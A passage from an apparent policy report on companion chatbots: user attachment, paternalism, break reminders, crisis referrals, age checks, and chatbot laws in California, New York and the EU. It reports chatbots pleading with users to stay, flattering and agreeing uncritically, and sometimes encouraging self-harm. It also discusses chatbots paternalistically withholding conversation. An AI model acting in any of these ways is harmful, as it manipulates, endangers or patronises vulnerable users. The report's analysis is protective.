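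Nobody has tested this reply, and it might score poorly on a benchmark such as INTIMA, where a follow-up question can count as an attempt to keep the user talking. She would also get irritated if she heard a version of it every Friday. Once she has explained about Dana, the chatbot should remember the answer and drop the subject unless she returns to it or something changes. If she mentions in November that a colleague invited her for a drink, that is a better time to encourage her than any the chatbot could create.

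### When redirection feels like abandonment

People often confide in a chatbot because they expect a person to judge them or get tired of them. If the chatbot suggests talking to someone else, they may conclude that it has had enough of them too. Even a sensible suggestion can have this effect, as it did on the woman in Nguyen's study who couldn't afford the therapist her chatbot recommended.

OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling the model that it should "never change or quit the conversation" when a user discusses mental health. But the Raine family's lawsuit criticises a similar instruction from 2024, which the family says kept ChatGPT talking to their son about suicide when it should have stopped. To avoid both abandoning the user and adding to the harm, a chatbot can stay in the conversation but change how it responds. It can refuse to discuss methods of suicide, ask whether he is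 safe, and keep talking to him while he calls someone.

In less urgent conversations, a suggestion to contact a friend will probably seem less like a dismissal if the chatbot responds to the problem first and stays available whatever the user decides. This is a reasonable guess based on how people treat each other. Researchers could easily test the effect of order by giving users the same sentences in different orders.

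New boundaries may distress existing users, such as someone who has had an affectionate chatbot for a year and suddenly finds it suggesting that they talk to other people instead. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality was updated. A company that adds boundaries should therefore tell users beforehand and explain that they did nothing to cause the change. If the old behaviour was dangerous, though, leaving it in place may do more harm than a change that saddens users for a few weeks.

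### When it is paternalistic

An adult who says he is happy with his AI girlfriend may reasonably object when software tells him to meet people. He didn't ask for advice, and the company doesn't know what his life is like. Askell and Carlsmith take this complaint seriously. The faults they list in a cautious model include lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about their ability to make their own decisions.

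A chatbot that deliberately becomes duller, or refuses to talk until the user has phoned his brother, takes an option away from him for his own good. A competent adult can fairly complain about this, and the October 2026 Model Spec's text on reflection supports his complaint. He has a much weaker complaint about a single question, because asking a question or mentioning a fact leaves his options unchanged. His complaint is weaker still if he can ask the chatbot not to raise the subject again and it usually complies.

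The root rule on real-world ties is harder to defend in this way, because no user can waive it. Its best defence is that it prohibits only AI relationships that undermine a person's relationships with other people. It wouldn't affect a man who enjoys his AI girlfriend and still sees his friends. But the model has to infer this from what he writes, so it will sometimes block harmless relationships and allow harmful ones.

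A chatbot that won't sincerely say "I love you" is not being paternalistic if its reason is honesty. It has no duty to make a claim it can't support just because the user wants to hear it. Fiction is different, since a user who asks for a love story knows that the character's lines are a performance. The constitution's rule on truthfulness covers only sincere assertions, so it allows such stories. A chatbot can play a devoted lover for an adult and still answer honestly when the user steps out of the story and asks whether any of it is real.

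### When there is nobody to be sent to

If a housebound widower whose children live abroad has told a chatbot about his situation, encouraging him to lean on his friends will remind him that he has none. Other users have people around them, but it would be unsafe to confide in them. A chatbot should not tell a 16-year-old that he can always talk to his family if his parents would throw him out for being gay.

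The chatbot should therefore find out who a user has in his life before suggesting that he turn to them. It can also suggest contact with people who aren't close friends. In the UBC experiment, exchanging a few messages a day with a student they barely knew made people less lonely. For a housebound man, similar contact might come from a telephone befriending service, an online chess club or a neighbour who collects his prescriptions. A general-purpose assistant can find a group that meets online, check what it costs and help him write the first message, which would help him more than a companion app's usual sympathy.

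Some people will try these and still be alone, or won't have the strength to try. The aim of adding to human ties gives little guidance for them, because they may have none. The third view of the AI's role is most persuasive here. If a chatbot is the best company a person can get this winter, it should be good company. It can ask about the chess game, remember his wife's name and let him talk about her without steering every conversation towards a support group.

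The chatbot should still avoid making itself harder to leave. A daughter may move home or a new neighbour may visit, and he would find it harder to accept their company if the chatbot had told him that nobody else would ever understand him.

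## Product limits and legal duties

A chatbot can give a good reply every time and still keep a 12-year-old up until three in the morning. So companies also set limits that don't depend on its replies, such as a cap on daily use or a check on the user's age, and some American states now require such limits. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a choice between leaving visible harms alone and acting on them with untested policies.

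### Limits on time

A *break reminder* appears after a set period and suggests stopping. OpenAI had added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions by October 2025. Reminders barely inconvenience users, but they are easy to dismiss. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that an online gambling site showed to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. The share of players who stopped was 0.67% after a plain message and 1.39% after one that added, among other things, that few people play for so long. Chatbot users may respond differently, but a reminder seems more likely to help someone who has lost track of time than someone who keeps chatting to avoid being alone.

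A *session limit* ends the conversation whether or not the user agrees. Heavier users had worse outcomes in the four-week trial of ChatGPT, but they chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that a cap would have helped them. JCOTS cites research suggesting that long conversations make delusional spirals more likely and can cause safeguards to fail. This is a stronger reason to limit the length of one conversation, which a company could do by starting a fresh one, than to limit hours per day. Users can also get around a cap by opening another company's app, and a cap may cut someone off during a crisis.

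### Crisis banners, rerouting and alerts

A *crisis banner* shows a helpline when software detects signs of suicidal intent. JCOTS describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as adolescents in health emergencies on 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants referred them to a specific service in 73.3% of cases and companion apps in 11.1%. A legal minimum standard for referrals could therefore change companion apps considerably. But the test measured whether a referral appeared, not whether it helped. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and a person who has seen the same number dozens of times may no longer read it.

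A banner also doesn't make the chatbot's reply safe. Another study that JCOTS cites examined more than 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it almost 10% of the time. These were unusually bad cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary users.

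*Rerouting* means passing a sensitive conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun doing this. The evidence that it helps is indirect. The October version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm more often than the August version did, so moving a user to the better model should improve the reply. But the user may notice the chatbot's manner change just after she has told it something frightening. A short explanation of the switch might make this less alarming.

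An *alert to a trusted contact* notifies someone such as a parent or a friend the user has named. It could save someone who would never phone a helpline. However, most alerts are false when the problem is rare, and a user who knows that the alert will go to her sister may stop mentioning suicide. The contact may also be the person she is afraid of. Adults should therefore choose their own contact while they are well, and a trained reviewer should check each alert before the company sends it, although this means that a stranger reads the conversation.

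### Limits based on age

*Age prediction* estimates a user's age from their behaviour. OpenAI uses it to give people it thinks are under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are children, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults:

- children correctly restricted: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- adults wrongly restricted: 900 × 0.05 = 45

A third of the restricted users would be adults, and ten children would still have the adult version. The restricted adults would have to prove their age to lift the restrictions, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan.

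*Parental controls* let a parent restrict a child's account. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap all offer them, but people JCOTS interviewed said some features don't work well for parents, who also have to manage separate settings for each product. The controls help least when parents pay no attention to their children, and those children may have the most reason to confide in a chatbot.

Character.AI went furthest by ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. In the weeks before the ban, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. The ban removes the risk only for teenagers whom the company identifies as minors and who don't move to another chatbot. In the test of 25 chatbots, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps 22.2%. A teenager who switches to ChatGPT may therefore be safer in a crisis, but one who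 switches to an obscure companion app may be worse off.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have two reasons for requiring chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Reminders are meant to prevent deception, since some users might otherwise think a person is typing, and to interrupt attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York assembly member Alex Bores argues that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts this.

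Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the second reason in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They think mandatory reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A man who opens the app because he has nobody to talk to would, in effect, be reminded that he still has nobody. The Independent summarises the risk as a source of distress on top of whatever led the person to the chatbot.

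The two researchers don't want to abolish reminders. Laestadius says researchers need to identify when to send or pause them. The pair also want studies of how reminders are worded and how they affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

Several experiments are relevant to the dispute, but they don't settle it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice affected people's judgement just as much when they believed an AI had written it. In the first loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely afterwards, so knowing this doesn't seem to remove the comfort. But these participants had only just started using the chatbot, and a reminder may feel different to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

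The usual wording may also fail to address the belief that keeps people attached. The teenager on Reddit who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot already knew it wasn't real. A month of using a warm model made people more inclined to believe that AI systems have feelings, which someone can believe while accepting that the system isn't human. Telling users "You don't need to stay for its sake" would address the guilt directly, without requiring the company to decide whether AI can be conscious.

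A trial could randomly assign users to see a notice at the start of a chat, after a fixed time, or once a distressing subject has passed, then measure their mood and attachment some weeks later. New York law now requires the first two notices, so a company there could vary the wording but couldn't omit them for any user.

### California

California has two companion-chatbot laws. The first, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers Californians an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what the system can do,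 not on how the company markets it.

Under SB 243, operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. From July 2027 they must report how many crisis referrals they make each year, but not whether anyone used them. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

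Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064* reproduces, he promised to find a way to protect children that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The result was SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

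Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must, from 1 July 2027, set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from age 16
- no push notifications
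- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, these rules apply to it as well, and the time a 15-year-old spends asking it about algebra counts toward her two-hour limit. The time limits contain no explicit exception for a child who is in distress when time runs out.

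Under California's chatbot legislation, an operator may respond to a child's credible and imminent threat of self-harm by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct connection to a helpline. This is narrower than the rule reported in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator can't rely on notifying a parent where this risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any notification. Once the operator knows that the child's conversations have led to death or serious self-harm, it has a general duty to notify a parent where practicable.

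Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently let a chatbot pressure 10,000 children to keep chatting, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, assuming one violation per child. A child can also sue, but must show that the violation caused actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The child therefore faces the same difficulty of proving what caused their decline.

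The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companion apps, including the ones that did worst in the crisis test, while OpenAI and Google will have to comply.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. On a plain reading, neither law will require break reminders for children during those six months.

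### New York and other states

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, protects adults as well as children. Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) also requires operators to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Someone who chats for 40 minutes every night would therefore see the opening notice up to 365 times a year but never the three-hour reminder.

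The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that New York's AI companion law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its general-purpose assistant, where most emotional use happens. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

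JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Many follow SB 243 in combining regular AI disclosures, crisis protocols and extra rules for minors, usually with enforcement by the attorney general. Colorado's law goes further by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

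### The European Union

Two articles of the EU's AI Act apply to companion chatbots, although the Act has no separate category for them. Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It also prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques, whoever the user is. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

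A child clearly falls within Article 5, but a newly bereaved adult may not, because the article doesn't mention grief or loneliness. Article 5 also requires significant harm. A manipulative goodbye that keeps someone online for another 80 seconds would hardly meet that requirement, so a regulator would need evidence of how such goodbyes affect a user over months.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. It doesn't require repeated reminders. National authorities enforce it, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

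### Federal bills, inquiries and lawsuits

The U.S. Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS reported in August 2026. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources, AI disclosures and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but would also stop states from legislating on the same matters.

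In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered several companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety, limit children's use and inform parents of the risks. The companies included Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. Such an inquiry gathers information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could still be valuable because the companies hold much of the evidence that outside researchers lack.

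States have sued under older laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over design it calls deceptive and addictive. Pennsylvania followed in May over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". In June, Florida accused OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT in a way that leads people to think it has clinical expertise. Florida's claim may be easier to prove than the families' claims because the state can compare what OpenAI said about ChatGPT with what the company knew, and does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

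### Regulating design or content

JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate chatbots' design features rather than their content. One content-based bill it reviewed, HB 635, would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were *capable* of encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use. Because a language model's replies are unpredictable, no developer can promise that its chatbot will never do so, and the bill, read literally, would have banned nearly all companion chatbots for minors.

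The design rules JCOTS suggests would apply to all chatbots, however companies market them. Users would get a break reminder every two hours and a summary of their use, and could leave without obstruction. By default, the chatbot would flatter less, avoid human-like self-presentation and refuse romantic conversation, but adults with an account could change these settings. JCOTS also suggests that the state collect reports of harm and review the law after a year.

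The distinction is clear for a timer or a notification, which works the same way whatever the conversation is about, but much less clear for flattery. A chatbot's personality consists largely of the words it produces, so a rule against flattering design also restricts which sentences the chatbot may write. A rule against obstructive goodbyes does the same, except where it concerns a hidden exit button.

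JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of a bill related to Adam's Law, likewise conceded that the full effects of turning to AI in place of people are unknown. But the evidence is much better for some features than for others, and the law doesn't follow it closely:

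| Feature | Evidence | Position in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to stay after a goodbye | Experiments show that it prolongs chats | Restricted for children from July 2027 under Adam's Law |
| Constant agreement | Experiments show that it makes people surer they are right | Adam's Law restricts excessive praise of children |
| Memory | Trials found little or no effect on closeness | Off by default for children under Adam's Law |
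| Long use | Linked to worse outcomes, but the cause is unclear | Capped by default for children under Adam's Law |
| No reminder that the chatbot is an AI | Effect on attachment is uncertain | Reminders required for all companion users in New York and for known minors under SB 243 |

The clearest gap in these laws concerns manipulative goodbyes, in which a chatbot tries to keep a user from leaving. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law mentions them, so a companion app in either state may plead with an adult to stay as long as it reminds him on time that it isn't human. Even Adam's Law may not cover the most effective tactic, which is to hint that the chatbot has something left to say. "Please don't leave" discourages a break, but a hint only makes the user curious. The law may also miss agreement, because a chatbot that tells a girl she was right to stop speaking to her best friend isn't necessarily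 praising her.

The memory rule has weak support as a way to prevent attachment, but it has other justifications. It limits how much intimate detail a company accumulates about a child. Its text also mentions the risk that memory will weaken safety measures by bringing back dangerous topics, which is a more plausible danger than excessive closeness. However, a child with a chronic illness would have to explain it again in each new conversation unless a parent changed the setting.

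### Privacy, adults' access and free speech

To protect children, companies need to know which users are children, and finding out can expose everyone's data. California limits the intrusion by having the phone's operating system send an app only the user's age bracket, one of four. On the web, where that signal may be missing, the state's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a user's own statement of age. Adam's Law also reduces privacy for children in danger. Once an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child's conversations have led to death or serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time.

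Adults can lose access too. An operator that doesn't want to check ages may apply the child settings to everyone, so an adult could face a one-hour limit until the operator knows they aren't a child. This kind of side effect has a precedent. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika partly because of risks to children, and the company removed erotic role-play around the same time. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes a sanction meant to protect children that instead harmed chatbot users who were vulnerable to crisis.

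The free-speech objection is that the First Amendment may protect a chatbot's output, or at least the user's right to receive it, but courts have not settled this. JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and the lawyer Kandi Parsons says companies generally prefer everyone in a market to follow the same rules, though she expects challenges if states pass more restrictive laws (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*).

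Such a challenge would probably first threaten the best-supported rules, those against flattery and discouraging breaks. These rules restrict particular statements, and courts usually examine such restrictions more strictly. A time limit applies whatever the chatbot says, so a state can defend it without judging any message. If a court strikes down one provision of Adam's Law, the others can survive, so California could keep the time limit but lose the rule against pressuring a child to stay.
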